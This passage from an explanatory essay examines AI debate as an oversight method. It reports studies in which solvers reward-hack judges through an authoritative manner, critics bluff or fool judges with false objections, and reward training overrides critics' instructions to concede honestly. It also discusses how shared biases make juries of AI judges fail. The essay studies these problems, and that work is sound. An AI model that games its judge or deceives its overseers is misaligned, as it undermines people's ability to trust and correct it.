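Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions eventually got worse. AI researchers call this reward hacking, because the solver gets more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes than by doing the task well. It did this partly through manner, such as writing with more authority. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

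That accuracy stayed near its peak matters more than the two-point improvement. On questions without known answers, nobody could tell when a model trained by one-sided approval had started to get worse, or therefore when to stop training it.

Debate had this benefit only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critiques. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. A longer critique may contain more argument, so length is not purely a matter of style. But the critic won even against correct solutions, so the judge was giving length too much weight. Limits of up to 150 words solved the problem, although they left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

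With the 150-word limit, critics also became more aggressive and emphatic. In separate runs with a deliberately weakened judge, critics often bluffed, and solvers who could reply became emphatic and accusatory in turn. Yet the weakened judge was more reliable when it saw these replies than when it didn't. The content of the replies may have outweighed their tone, or the two sides' emphasis may have cancelled out. Kenton and colleagues describe the style from reading transcripts and did not test its effect. They could test it by removing the emphasis from the same transcripts and having the judge vote again.

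Training also removed a kind of reluctant testimony. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws. Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right, although this lowered their reward. Such concessions are useful evidence, like the accountant's admission. By late in training, critics rarely conceded, and those told to be honest behaved just like those told to attack, because training for reward had overridden their instructions.

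Mathematics is probably a favourable setting for debate, since a critic can point to a particular line and the judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments on questions of value, which calculation can't settle. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

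### Models arguing for positions they hold

Quintilian believed that speakers persuade best when they feel what they say. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on four language models, using moral dilemmas and other questions without an accepted answer. They counted a position as a model's belief if the model chose it most often in five attempts and still chose it when they reworded the question. Passing this test shows that a model answered consistently, but doesn't show that it had convictions or feelings. The models debated one another on the 145 questions that remained after the test, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

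All four debaters were more persuasive when defending positions they held. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same debater, it preferred those for the position the debater did not hold. It generally found them clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

The judge's own opinions could produce wins for sincere debaters with worse arguments, even if sincerity itself had no effect. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, even though the debaters and their arguments changed.

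Suppose a judge chooses the side it already favours 80% of the time, whatever the debaters argue, and shares a debater's own view on 75% of questions. The debater will then win 65% of the time when it argues for what it believes and 35% of the time when it argues for the opposite, even though its sincerity has no effect on the judge. This much agreement between language models is plausible because they learn from similar texts.

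The quality ratings are also hard to compare with the verdicts, because a different model gave the ratings and it read single arguments instead of whole debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, but they doubt this explanation applies to AI. A simpler possibility is that models mostly hold the more obvious position, and the less obvious one takes more explanation to defend. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could measure the judge's opinion before the debate, then look only at questions on which the judge and the debater disagree.

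When the models could choose a side, they often argued for the judge's side if they had read that the judge's views opposed their own. Such an advocate may sound convincing to that judge, but its choice of side is weak evidence of which answer is better.

### Juries of judges

Several judges might do better than one unreliable judge. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges err independently and each is right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, however, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time. Irving and Askell note that voting can make weakly bad judgments worse in this way.

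A bias that the judges share breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the false side makes a moving appeal in 20% of debates, and that each judge is right 20% of the time in those debates and 70% of the time in the rest.

| Type of debate | One judge | Majority of seven | Very large jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moving appeal | 70% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
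| Moving appeal for the false answer | 20% | 3% | Nearly 0% |
| All debates | 60% | 71% | About 80% |

Average accuracy improves as the jury grows, but the jury becomes almost certain to be wrong whenever the false side makes a moving appeal. Debaters in training would learn to make such appeals more often, and average accuracy would fall. An experimenter who measured accuracy only on ordinary debates would miss this weakness.

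Carro and colleagues tried several ways of combining judges. The people whose verdicts they grouped after the debates were individually right 61.3% of the time. A simple majority vote raised this only to 62.5%, while a vote weighted by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Weighting by confidence may have helped because people who felt surer after a debate were more often right, but that could change if debaters learned to make judges feel sure.

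Discussion did not improve people's accuracy either. Those who judged a debate and then discussed it in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. This doesn't contradict the Norwegian experiment in which discussion reduced the effect of a complainant's tears, because these debates contained no such display.

Shared errors can survive discussion in panels of language models. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority (25% against 8%). Minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, more often than those with the false belief adopted it (18%). Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49%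 to 44%, and using seven copies instead of three brought no reliable improvement.

Discussion did help panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the improvement could come from either kind of variety. Mixing models should help against emotional appeals only if the models respond to them differently. The same is true of people. If most people find a reluctant tone honest, most members of a larger or more varied jury will too.
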